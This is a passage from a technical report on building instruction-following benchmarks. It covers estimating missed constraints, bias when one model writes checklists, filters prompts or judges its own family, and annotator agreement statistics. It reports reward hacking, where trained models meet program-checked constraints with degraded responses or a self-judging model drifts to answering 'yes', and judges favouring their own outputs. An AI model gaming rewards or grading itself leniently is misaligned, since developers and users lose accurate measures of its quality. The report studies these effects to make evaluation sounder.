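Comparing a draft with an expert's checklist doesn't reveal constraints missing from both. Software engineers have the same problem when they inspect a document for defects, because nobody knows how many it contains. Since 1992 they have used a method that biologists use to count animals, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many of a second catch have marks. In an inspection, the defects one inspector finds are the first catch, and those another finds are the second.

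The formula given earlier for two experts who write separate checklists, $\hat{N} = n_1 n_2 / m$, also works when the extractor replaces one of them, as long as the remaining expert lists the constraints before seeing the extractor's draft. If the extractor finds 9 constraints, the expert finds 8, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is again 12, one more than the 11 on the merged list.

If the lists have nothing in common, the formula divides by zero. A variant by the statistician Douglas Chapman avoids this. An earlier experiment described in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) applied it to two automatic extractions of the same citation links. For the two lists above, it gives

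$$\hat{N} = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{10 \times 9}{7} - 1 \approx 11.9$$

An estimate for a single prompt is very sensitive to individual decisions about which items match. The first formula gives 14.4 with five shared constraints instead of six, and 10.3 with seven. A builder should therefore add up the counts over many prompts before applying the formula.

Invented items also distort the result, because the formula treats every item as a real constraint. If three of the extractor's nine items were invented and the expert listed none of them, the correct counts are 6 for the extractor, 8 for the expert and 6 shared. The estimate then falls from 12 to 8, which would make the expert's list complete. Someone has to remove the invented items before doing the calculation.

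A more stubborn problem is that the extractor and the expert tend to miss the same constraints. Suppose a set of prompts has 20 constraints. Ten are easy, and the extractor and the expert each find 90% of them. Ten are hard, and each finds 30% of them. Even if the two work independently, the expected counts are:

| | Easy constraints | Hard constraints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 10 | 10 | 20 |
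| Found by the extractor | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Found by the expert | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Found by both | 8.1 | 0.9 | 9 |

The two searches each found 12 constraints, 9 of which were the same, so the estimated total is 12 × 12 / 9 = 16. The merged list of 15 is missing five constraints, but the estimate implies that it is missing only one. The estimate is too low because most of the overlap comes from easy constraints, which makes both searches look more thorough than they were.

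This is true in general. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the probabilities that the extractor and the expert find constraint $i$, with averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$. For a large number of constraints,

$$\frac{\hat{N}}{N} \approx \frac{\bar a\,\bar b}{\bar a\,\bar b + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b)}$$

If constraints that are hard for one are also hard for the other, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. In the example, the average is 0.6 for both and the covariance is 0.09, so the ratio is 0.36/0.45, or 80%. Constraints that neither could find, such as those that depend on a profession's unwritten rules, don't affect the estimate.

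Studies of software inspections confirm the direction of the error. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that capture-recapture underestimates the remaining faults because real inspections do not fully meet its assumptions. One extractor and one expert make only two inspectors, and *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial.

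Most of the evaluations in the 2004 review recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. For two lists, its simplest form takes the length of the merged list and adds half the number of items that appear on only one list. In the example with 20 constraints, the merged list has 15 items and six of them are on only one list, so the estimate is 15 + 6/2 = 18. This is closer to 20 than the earlier estimate of 16, but still too low.

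A builder can therefore treat the estimate as a rough minimum for the number of missing constraints. A high estimate means the checklists need more work, but an estimate of zero is weak evidence that they are complete. More lists would help, especially from people with different backgrounds, and using a sample of perhaps 50 prompts would keep the cost down.

Researchers can also measure the error directly. In two experiments with software requirements, a team led by Lionel Briand put 15 to 29 known defects back into each document before the inspectors read it, so the team could compare each estimate with the true number. Someone building an evaluation set could do the same by writing 20 or 30 prompts around known constraints, some explicit and some implied, and mixing them in with the real prompts. If the estimate for these added prompts is only 80% of the known total, the estimate for the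 real prompts is probably at least as far off.

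## Circularity between extractor, judge and tested model

Leaving a requirement off a checklist helps any model that would have failed it, but may not help all models equally. If GPT-4o drafts the checklists and is also one of the tested models, the requirements it misses when drafting may be the same ones it breaks when responding. Builders also use models to judge responses, choose prompts and train other models, and each use can distort the scores in a different way.

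| Arrangement | Likely effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| The extractor belongs to the same family as a tested model | Too high for that family, if it tends to break the constraints the extractor omits |
| The extractor is also the judge | Too high for models that read prompts as it does, too low for models that read them differently |
| A model decides which prompts stay in the set | Too high for that model if the set keeps prompts it solves, too low if the set keeps prompts it fails |
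| The checklists, or the model that writes them, also supply a training reward | Too high for the trained model, compared with how well it serves users |

A family here means related models from one developer, such as Anthropic's Claude models.

### The noticing argument

The concern about a related extractor rests on three premises:

1. An extractor lists only the constraints it notices.
2. Models tend to break the constraints they don't notice.
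3. Models from the same family tend to miss the same constraints.

If all three are true, the checklists will lack many of the constraints that the extractor's relatives break, which flatters those models.

Let $u$ be the share of real constraints that the checklists omit, $L$ a model's success rate on the listed constraints, and $O$ its success rate on the omitted ones. Its measured score is $L$, so the score is too high by

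$$L - [(1-u)L + uO] = u(L - O)$$

Suppose the checklists omit 20% of the constraints. Model A, from the same family as the extractor, satisfies 90% of the listed constraints and 50% of the omitted ones. Model B satisfies 84% and 74%. Both satisfy 82% of all the constraints, but A scores 90% on the checklists and B scores 84%. If B had also done 40 points worse on the omitted constraints than on the listed ones, both scores would be 8 points too high and the comparison would still be fair. A family gains an advantage only if its pass rate drops more on the omitted constraints than other models' pass rates do.

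Extractors omit some constraints for reasons other than overlooking them. GPT-4o may have left "only the first hour" off a WildIFEval checklist because it treated those words as part of the task, and some extraction prompts include an instruction to ignore words like "clear". A model from another developer would probably make the same omissions under the same instructions.

A bigger problem for the argument is that a model can list a constraint and still break it. GPT-4 drafted the constraint lists for RealInstruct and then failed some of those constraints when it was tested.

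Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, measured how often models depart from constraints they can restate correctly. Seven models developed research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints. Over several turns, the user pushed for changes, such as more novelty or another component. After each of the first five turns, the model was asked to restate the constraints in a separate call, and its answer was kept out of the conversation. The final restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, but a Claude Opus 4.6 judge found that the final proposals departed from at least one correctly restated constraint in 7.9% of GPT-5.4's runs and 93.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's.

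Those rates include constraints that a proposal only stretched, which made up about nine in ten cases. They also depend heavily on the judge, and with GPT-5.4 they ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. Human raters found outright violations in 36.6% of the runs with this pressure that they checked, compared with 7.7% of single responses. Even 36.6% is high, given that the models could recite the rules.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) gives two examples of the same failure within a single response. In one, a small Qwen model must write two poems about dyed hair totaling at least 300 words. Its written reasoning accounts for the length requirement, but the poems are still too short.

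These results show that "notice" is ambiguous. It can mean that an extractor lists a constraint when asked to, or that a writer takes the constraint into account while writing. The argument depends on the two coinciding, and Kruthof's experiment shows that they often don't. A request for a list directs the model to the constraints, so the model can list requirements that it neglects when it writes.

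Many failures also occur because the model lacks the skill to satisfy a constraint. When a ComplexIF task had only one constraint checked by a program, the 14 models that Xu and colleagues tested satisfied it 33.4% of the time on average. They were as likely to satisfy a constraint from the opening message as one stated just before the final response. A model is unlikely to overlook the only formatting rule in a conversation, but it may be unable to put a keyword at an exact position.

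The argument is more convincing for implicit constraints. A model that doesn't connect "elderly" with rest breaks will neither list the breaks as a constraint nor include them when it plans a walking tour. Kruthof's briefs labeled their constraints as such, so they can't show how often this happens. *RubricBench* shows that extractors miss many of the experts' items, but not whether models from the extractor's own family are especially likely to fail those items.

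### Do models from one family make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

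Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller one. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar pattern among judges that chose the better of two responses. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models and 0.42 for pairs of leading models from different developers. It was 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one.

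Neither study measured omitted constraints, but together they suggest that other strong models would also miss most of the constraints a strong extractor misses. If so, omissions raise the scores of all the leading models, and using an extractor from another developer may do little to correct this. Models from the extractor's own family would gain an additional, smaller advantage.

### Benchmarks that a tested model helped to write

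The most direct evidence of favoritism comes from benchmarks that models wrote themselves. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models each write one benchmark for mathematics and one for language understanding. They divided each model's score by the average score of all seven and compared this ratio with the one on a human-written benchmark. They then had the model supply only one part of the benchmark at a time to see which part caused the advantage.

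| What the tested model supplied | Gain in mathematics | Gain in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The questions and the answer key | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Only the answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Only the questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Only the wording of the questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

A gain of 0.103 means that a model with an average score on the human-written mathematics test would score about 10% above average on its own test. Most of the gain came from the answer key. A model that made a mistake in the key tended to repeat it when taking the test, so its wrong answer counted as correct.

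Wrong checklist items can also favor models related to the extractor. Suppose a British user asks for a notice about a meeting on 3/4, meaning April 3, and the extractor writes an item that requires the notice to say March 4. A related model that misreads the date in the same way passes, while a model that reads it correctly fails. This favoritism doesn't depend on the noticing argument, which concerns missing items.

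Circularity can also lower the scores of better models from any family. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, the scores were too high for less accurate models, especially those related to it, and too low for more accurate ones. Benchmarks stay in use longer than the models that help build them, so a checklist from an older extractor may penalize newer models for interpreting prompts more accurately than the extractor did.

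Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied models that both write a test and grade it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara to be translated into English. Each then graded all three models' translations and ranked itself first.

The table below shows how many places higher each of the three models ranks on its own test than it does, on average, on the other two models' tests.

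| Model | Wrote the texts, independent grading | Wrote the texts and graded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Using the same model for both jobs increased the bias for all three models, though barely for GPT-4.1. The languages matter because each model wrote in them with its own repetitive style. When the models wrote chatbot prompts in English, the advantage was close to zero for Gemini and Claude and about 0.2 places for GPT-4.1. An extractor doesn't write the user's prompt, so this style bias should be even smaller in an instruction-following set built from real requests.

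Using the same model as extractor and judge is riskiest when items are vague. A model that writes "Is the response concise?" will later apply its own standard of conciseness, and so favor models that write similarly. A different judge would at least apply a different standard, but it would still miss any constraint the extractor left off the list.

### Judges that grade their own family

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judges still favor themselves when they only have to answer yes/no items. Twelve models from five developers responded to the same prompts and then judged one another's responses. Two of the benchmarks have items that a program can check: IFEval, and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, where each item is a test that the code must pass. The program's verdicts show which items a response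 really failed, so the study could count how often each judge wrongly passed a failed item. The measure of self-preference is

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failed items that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failed items that it passes}}$$

A judge that is equally lenient to everyone has a ratio of 1. Here are five of the twelve judges, with 95% confidence intervals:

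| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) |

Pombal and colleagues emphasize that judges can be over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed item when the response is their own. Six of the twelve judges exceeded that figure on LiveCodeBench. On IFEval, which is much closer to this report's subject, no judge reached 50%, and only Qwen 3 235B and Gemma 3 27B were significantly more likely to wrongly pass a failed item when the response was their own.

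GPT-5's ratio of 20 partly reflects its skill, because a strong model's coding mistakes are hard for any judge to spot. When the researchers compared only responses that were about equally hard to judge, its ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and 0 in the easiest.

Even a moderate ratio can affect a ranking. Suppose two models each fail 10% of the items, and one of them is also the judge. If it wrongly passes 20% of the other model's failures but 30% of its own, the measured constraint success rates are 92% for the other model and 93% for the judge. With six independent items per prompt, the measured instruction success rates are 61% and 65%, although the two models are equally good.

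The third benchmark, HealthBench, has criteria that no program can check, so the study used the majority verdict of five large judges, one from each developer, as a reference. It also corrected for each judge's general leniency. GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. But five of the twelve judges scored themselves slightly lower than expected from this reference.

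The bias was comparatively low for HealthBench's criteria on following instructions and higher for those on communication and emergency referrals. A checklist of explicit constraints should therefore be less prone to this bias than one with many items about tone or helpfulness.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found self-preference in all eight of the newer models it tested, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each then gave all eight answers to every question a score from 0 to 5 on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked them without being told which model had written which.

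On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was about the same without the criteria (1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions). Revealing the models' names reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 on a sample of 200. The effect was about half as large in 200 simulated consultations.

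Self-preference looks more consistent in the rankings than in the scores, which are what a checklist produces. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower out of 5. It may just be a strict grader. The study shows that judges rate their own answers differently than other judges do, but physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so it can't yet show whose ratings are more accurate.

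### Models that choose the prompts

Bias can also arise before anyone writes a checklist. Lior and colleagues built the first version of WildIFEval from the requests that Llama 3.1 405B was most confident contained a constraint. A request whose constraints the model failed to detect would not have entered the set.

Xu and colleagues use a strong model to decide which tasks in ComplexIF are solvable. The model produces up to eight responses to each task, and the task stays only if at least one response satisfies every constraint. This removes the impossible tasks that can arise when a program combines constraints.

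The filter also removes some tasks that are possible but difficult for the selecting model. If the model solves a task with probability $p$ on each try, the chance that the task stays is

$$1 - (1-p)^8$$

This is over 99% for a task the model solves half the time, 57% for one it solves 10% of the time, and 34% for one it solves 5% of the time.

The tasks that disappear may be ones that another model handles well. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and models A and B each have a weakness that the other lacks:

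| Tasks | A's success rate | B's success rate | Tasks left after A's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 90% | 90% | 600 |
| 200 | 90% | 5% | 200 |
| 200 | 5% | 90% | 67 |

Both models solve 73% of the original tasks. After the filter, A scores 83% and B scores 70%. This 13-point gap would be 20 points with only one try instead of eight. Real models have less distinct weaknesses than these two, so the actual bias is probably smaller.

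In the half of ComplexIF that tests meaning and tone, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the user's messages and the checklist items, produced the responses for the filter, and served as one of the three judges. It also came first among the 14 tested models. In the half with program-checked constraints, GPT-5.4 handled most of the filtering and was not tested, and both Gemini models beat Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked third in the first half and sixth in the second.

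Opus 4.6 may simply be better at tone than at exact formatting. Its role as a judge probably had little effect on its rank, because all three judges ranked the models almost identically. But the judges all used the same items and tasks, so their agreement can't rule out that Opus 4.6 gained an advantage from writing the items or choosing the tasks. Testing this would require rebuilding a sample of tasks with another model and checking whether Opus 4.6 still came first.

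Selecting prompts that a model fails, as AdvancedIF's filter does, has the opposite effect. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that, in tests of whether one sentence follows from another, sets selected this way could be unfairly hard for models built on the same base as the selecting model. With the strongest selecting models, scores on two datasets also narrowed to a range of about 35% to 45%, so a few questions could change a model's rank.

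The bias in ComplexIF seems the easier of the two to justify, because a benchmark with impossible tasks is worse than one that slightly favors a known model. A builder can also avoid most of the favoritism by keeping a task if any of several unrelated models solves it. In the example above, a filter that accepted a solution from either A or B would keep nearly all 1,000 tasks, and the two models would tie again.

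### Checklists as training rewards

If developers reward a model for satisfying the test's own checklists, its score is poor evidence of how it handles other prompts. Training on new prompts causes a less obvious problem if the same extractor writes the checklists. The model learns to include what that extractor usually lists, such as an apology in every notice, and to neglect what the extractor usually omits. These habits will raise its score on an evaluation set built with the same extractor, whether or not they help users.

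If the judge also changes during training, the reward can stop measuring response quality. Dash and colleagues trained a model with its own verdicts as the reward, so every update also changed the judge. The model could raise its reward by writing better responses or by answering "yes" more often, and it drifted toward answering "yes" to almost everything. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The fall was visible because a program grades IFEval, whereas the score would have risen if the model had graded its own test.

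Dash and colleagues prevented the collapse by also training the model on verdicts known to be correct and by penalizing "yes" votes on items in failed responses. The score rose to 77.0% with these safeguards and to 85.0% with an outside judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

Checking constraints with a program avoids relying on a judge that drifts, but models can still satisfy the checks while doing the task worse, as happened in Pyatkin and colleagues' training experiment. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained small models in five configurations with program-checked constraints as the reward. The average IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of response quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 on a scale of 1 to 10.

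In one example, a response had to include exactly five numbers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got full marks for writing little more than the digits 0 to 4. Without that constraint, its answer to the same request was rated 9.3 for quality.

A separately built test can expose this. One of the trained models, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 18.1% to 12.4% on the single-request part of AdvancedIF, for which experts wrote the checklists. Yoon and colleagues also tried a reward that adds a bonus if the response, given the request without its constraints, is still about as probable as the model's answers before training. With this reward, the IFBench score rose less, to 34.6%, but quality stayed at 4.6.

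### Matching the remedy to the problem

No single remedy works for all four arrangements:

| Remedy | Related extractor | Extractor as judge | Selection by a model | Reuse as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from different families | Partly | Partly | Yes, if any of them can keep a prompt | Partly |
| Program checks | No | Only for items a program can check | No | No |
| A panel of judges | No | Partly | No | Partly |
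| Experts who list constraints before seeing model output | Yes | Yes for the list, no for the verdicts | Only if they also choose the prompts | Only if their list stays out of training |

Using a different model family for each role removes the most direct favoritism and takes almost no extra effort, so builders should do it by default. It can't remove blind spots that strong models share. Combining several extractors should help more, since one model may catch another's misreading. When Yuan and colleagues had models correct and reword one another's benchmarks and then combined the results, the correlation with human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

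Program checks treat every model the same way, but they test only the constraint as written in the item. If the extractor changed "under 80 words" to "about 80 words", the code will apply the wrong limit to every model.

Panels of judges reduce self-preference but don't eliminate it. On IFEval, the majority verdict of five judges from different families was at least as accurate as each member's verdicts and showed less self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that this came mainly from including good judges, and less from the variety of families. Dropping items on which judges disagreed could also reduce the bias, but in an instruction-following set this could remove the constraints on tone and meaning that a program can't check.

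A panel also contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. The formula for correlated items in the same prompt works for judges as well. Hossain and colleagues measured an error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, so the three were worth

$$\frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.56} \approx 1.4$$

independent judges. Adding weaker models can help. When five small models joined a panel of six leading ones, its worth rose from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time instead of 90.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone did better on the same data, at 93.3%, but on a second dataset the mixed panel was more accurate than those three. Changing the type of judge may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of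 judge, called a decision model.

Leaving a judge out whenever it would grade its own family creates a new bias if the judges differ in leniency. Suppose one of three judges gives every model 6 points more than the other two do. Leaving it out for its own family lowers that family's average by 2 points compared with everyone else's. This could easily happen in ComplexIF, where Opus 4.6 was the most lenient judge for 12 of the 14 models. It is better to choose judges from model families that aren't being tested or, if that isn't possible, to correct for each judge's average leniency before leaving any out.

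Of the remedies in the table, only having experts list the constraints before they see any model output can recover constraints that all the extractors missed. The experts could do this for perhaps 100 prompts instead of the whole set. A builder could then calculate each tested model's success rate on the constraints that the extractor listed and on those it omitted, and use $u(L - O)$ to find how much the omissions raise each model's score. If the scores of models related to the extractor rise clearly more than those of other models, the noticing argument holds for that set. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, although any builder with expert checklists, model drafts and the tested models' responses could make it.

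## Disagreement among annotators

Experts' checklists can correct an extractor's omissions only if the experts broadly agree on what belongs in them. Two people working on the notice about the water could disagree about three things:

| Disagreement over | Example |
|---|---|
| Whether a constraint exists | One reviewer adds an item on courtesy, and the other says the manager didn't ask for it |
| Where one item ends and the next begins | One reviewer writes a single item for the day and hours, and the other writes two |
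| Whether a response satisfies an item | A notice advises residents to "store some water beforehand", which one annotator finds alarming and the other doesn't |

Disagreement over whether a requirement exists is the most serious, because it changes what the set measures. Disagreement over where one requirement ends and another begins mostly changes how much each requirement counts, and disagreement over whether a response meets a requirement affects one response at a time.

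### Why papers mostly report agreement on verdicts

Verdicts are the easiest of the three to compare because two annotators answer the same questions about the same responses, so their answers can be compared one to one. Builders also need human verdicts to test their judge, so they usually have the data already.

When annotators disagree during checklist writing about whether a constraint exists or where it begins and ends, the disagreement tends to go unreported. Ferraz and colleagues did not report how often they disagreed about their 15 calibration requests. *RubricBench* doesn't give the share of the two annotators' criteria that remained after the senior reviewer merged them. For *IF-RewardBench*, a set for testing judges, annotators revised model-written checklists, but the paper reports agreement only for the later steps.

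High agreement on verdicts can hide much disagreement about what to test. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) shows this with models as evaluators. The average correlation between their scores was about 0.24 when each evaluator wrote its own rubric and about 0.62 when they shared one. Giving them only the names of five shared dimensions, without any criteria, more than doubled the original correlation. Human annotators may differ less than these models, but they too receive a shared list before anyone measures their agreement.

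### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two reviewers decide separately which of 100 candidate items to keep:

| | Second reviewer keeps | Second reviewer drops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer keeps | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First reviewer drops | 10 | 10 | 20 |
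| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 items, so $p_o$ is 0.80. Each keeps 80% of the items. If they had chosen at random at that rate, both would have kept an item 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both would have dropped it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so $p_e$ is 0.68. Kappa is then

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

or about 0.38. This is much less impressive than 80%, mainly because the reviewers rarely agree on what to drop. Each of them dropped 20 items, and the other agreed about only half of those.

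Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. In the next table the reviewers always agree on 80 items and split evenly on the other 20:

| Both keep | Both drop | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 70 | 10 | 80% | 68% | 0.38 |
| 78 | 2 | 80% | 79% | 0.05 |

Models satisfy most constraints in instruction-following evaluations, so "yes" is far more common than "no". This imbalance can make kappa low even when annotators usually agree. In *Exposía* (2026), a study of academic writing, two instructors graded students' research proposals and peer reviews. Their weighted agreement was higher for the peer reviews than for the proposals, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa, was lower because nearly all the reviews got similar scores on many criteria. A paper should therefore report the raw agreement and the share of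 "yes" answers alongside kappa.

Kappa is uninformative when one annotator gives the same answer every time. For *PRBench*, an independent expert marked each finished criterion "agree" or "disagree", and the paper reports 93.9% agreement on whether the criteria were valid. This is one of the few published figures on whether a constraint exists. If the writer of each criterion counts as having agreed with it, the writer's answers are all "agree". Chance agreement is then also 93.9%, so kappa is zero however good the criteria are.

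*ConRub-Med* (2026) has a better design than *PRBench* for measuring disagreement about whether a constraint exists and where its boundaries lie. Two medical experts independently labeled 272 criteria for medical validity, relevance, atomicity and whether each covered something the others did not. Both experts could answer no on every label, so kappa is meaningful for all four. Neither design can reveal disagreement about a constraint that is missing from the list.

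### When reviewers write their own lists

Kappa needs a fixed list of candidates because the calculation includes the items that both experts dropped. When two experts write checklists from scratch, nobody can count the requirements that both left out, because there is no limit to them. For a notice, for example, they could include writing it in Latin or making it rhyme.

The choice of candidates can greatly change kappa. If the builder in the example adds 100 absurd items and both reviewers drop them all, agreement rises to 90% and kappa to 0.79, although the reviewers still disagree about the same 20 items.

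The usual replacement is the F1 score between the two lists, which ignores everything that both left out. If the lists have $n_1$ and $n_2$ items, with $m$ in common, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{n_1 + n_2}$$

The two reviewers each kept 80 items, and 70 of these were the same, so their F1 score is 140/160, or 0.875. Kappa approaches 0.875 as the number of items that both reviewers dropped increases.

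F1 depends on a rule for deciding when two items match. Suppose two experts write these checklists for the water notice:

| First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|
| Is it a notice to the residents? | Is it a notice to the residents? |
| Does it give the day and hours? | Does it give the day? |
| | Does it give the hours? |
| Is it under 80 words? | Is it under 80 words? |
| Does it avoid alarming the residents? | Is it courteous? |

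*RubricBench* counts two items as a match only if they accept the same responses. Under that rule, only two pairs match here, and F1 is 4/9, or 0.44. A looser rule could count a requirement as covered if the other list includes it, whether in one item or several. The second expert's list then covers three of the first expert's four items (75%), and the first expert's list covers four of the second's five (80%), which gives an F1 of 0.77.

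Disagreement over constraint boundaries accounts for the difference between 0.44 and 0.77. The remaining disagreement is over whether a constraint exists, in this case about alarm and courtesy. Reporting both scores would show readers how much of each kind of disagreement there was, and would require no extra annotation.

Matching also adds some uncertainty. *RubricBench* ran two models from the same family as matchers on the full set, and they agreed on 85% of the decisions. Small differences in F1 between pairs of experts therefore mean little.

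### Two kappas in IF-RewardBench

*IF-RewardBench* (March 2026) has one of the most thorough annotation processes of any instruction-following set. Before anyone measured agreement, its builders manually removed instructions with unreasonable, ambiguous or inconsistent constraints. Language models then drafted checklists where the source benchmark had none, and annotators corrected the errors.

Two of 22 trained annotators judged each response independently, unless a program could check it. An inspector reviewed every verdict on which they disagreed and about a third of the rest. Annotators initially agreed on 92% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.67. In a later cross-validation, agreement was 95% and kappa was 0.87, which the paper calls "almost perfect".

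The increase in kappa looks much larger than the increase in agreement because the mix of answers changed. Assuming both annotators said "yes" at the same rate, that rate was about 86% for the first pair of figures and about 74% for the second. If the mix had stayed the same, 95% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.79. The mix probably changed because the cross-validation used pairs of responses in which one had to break a constraint that the other satisfied, which made violations more common.

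The second kappa compares the cross-validation annotators' answers with the final verdicts. These annotators could see the earlier verdicts and the reasons for them, so their agreement wasn't independent, and some of it may be due to anchoring.

In a separate, more informative test, new annotators and inspectors repeated the original process, and the builders compared their verdicts with the final ones. The average F1 score was 0.92 for satisfied constraints but 0.74 for violated ones. If precision and recall were equal, the new team missed about a quarter of the recorded violations, and about a quarter of the violations it reported were not in the record. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge model, scored 0.68 on violations, which is closer to the new team's 0.74 than to a perfect score of 1.

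The builders then turned the verdicts into preferences. They preferred one response to another only if it did at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. Two annotators checked each preference, and the builders kept the 71.2% that both found correct and unambiguous. Annotators removed pairs in which, for example, the response ranked lower was better written, or broke a constraint less severely than the other did.

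Removing these pairs makes sense in a test of judges, which needs reliable answers. But a judge in ordinary use will still have to rank such pairs, so its score on the remaining 71.2% probably overstates how well it ranks responses in general.

### Crowdworkers, experts and different statistics

Agreement was much lower on EvalJudge, which Ferraz and colleagues made to test judges on real users' constraints. It has 982 constraints from 294 RealInstruct requests, with responses from two small models. Two groups of crowdworkers each labeled every constraint as satisfied or not, and the authors added a third set of labels.

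Kappa between the two groups of crowdworkers was 0.44, and alpha for all three sets of labels was 0.61. Since 81.4% of the final labels are "satisfied", a kappa of 0.44 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 83%, so the crowdworkers disagreed on about one constraint in six. In the same paper, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B differ by only about 4 points in constraint success rate. Random labeling errors partly cancel out over a thousand items, but if annotators are consistently more or less strict with one model's style, the resulting bias does not cancel out and could easily exceed 4 points.

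A label was reviewed again whenever the crowdworkers and two GPT-4 models did not all agree, which happened for 28.3% of the constraints. This is higher than the rate of disagreement between people because disagreement from a single model was enough to trigger a review. Using the models this way was an efficient way to find doubtful labels, but it was slightly circular because the same models were then evaluated against the corrected labels.

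Purpura, Wang and colleagues reported much higher agreement in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (January 2026). Two experts checked 250 responses, and their agreement score was 0.94. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had agreement scores of 0.82 with one expert and 0.83 with the other.

The experts had an easier task than the crowdworkers. Their constraints came from a fixed pool of 21, often with a definition or an example. The builders had written these constraints into the prompts, so the experts could not disagree about whether a constraint existed. EvalJudge instead takes its constraints from real users' requests.

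The paper also doesn't state whether its agreement scores are kappas or raw percentages, which makes a large difference here. The judge evaluated eight of the 21 constraints, and for six of them it passed over 98% of the responses in the main experiment. A kappa of 0.82 would be excellent, but if the experts also passed most of the sample, a judge that passed every response could reach 82% raw agreement.

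Annotators sometimes disagree on a verdict because they interpret the wording of an item differently. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) compared two annotators, only one of whom had run workshops with members of the communities concerned. Their agreement was particularly low on images of a guide cane. The annotator who had not run workshops read one criterion as a ban on all embellishment, which was stricter than the community had intended. Because the two were applying different requirements, looking at the images again would not have resolved the disagreement.

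Disagreement also has causes other than vague wording. *Autorubric* (2026) sorted 2,793 verdicts by type of criterion and found disagreement on 27.9% of verdicts for criteria that call for critical analysis, compared with 21.5% of all verdicts. The rate was 36.7% for criteria with a numerical threshold, but that figure comes from only 30 verdicts.

### Items that don't correlate with human scores

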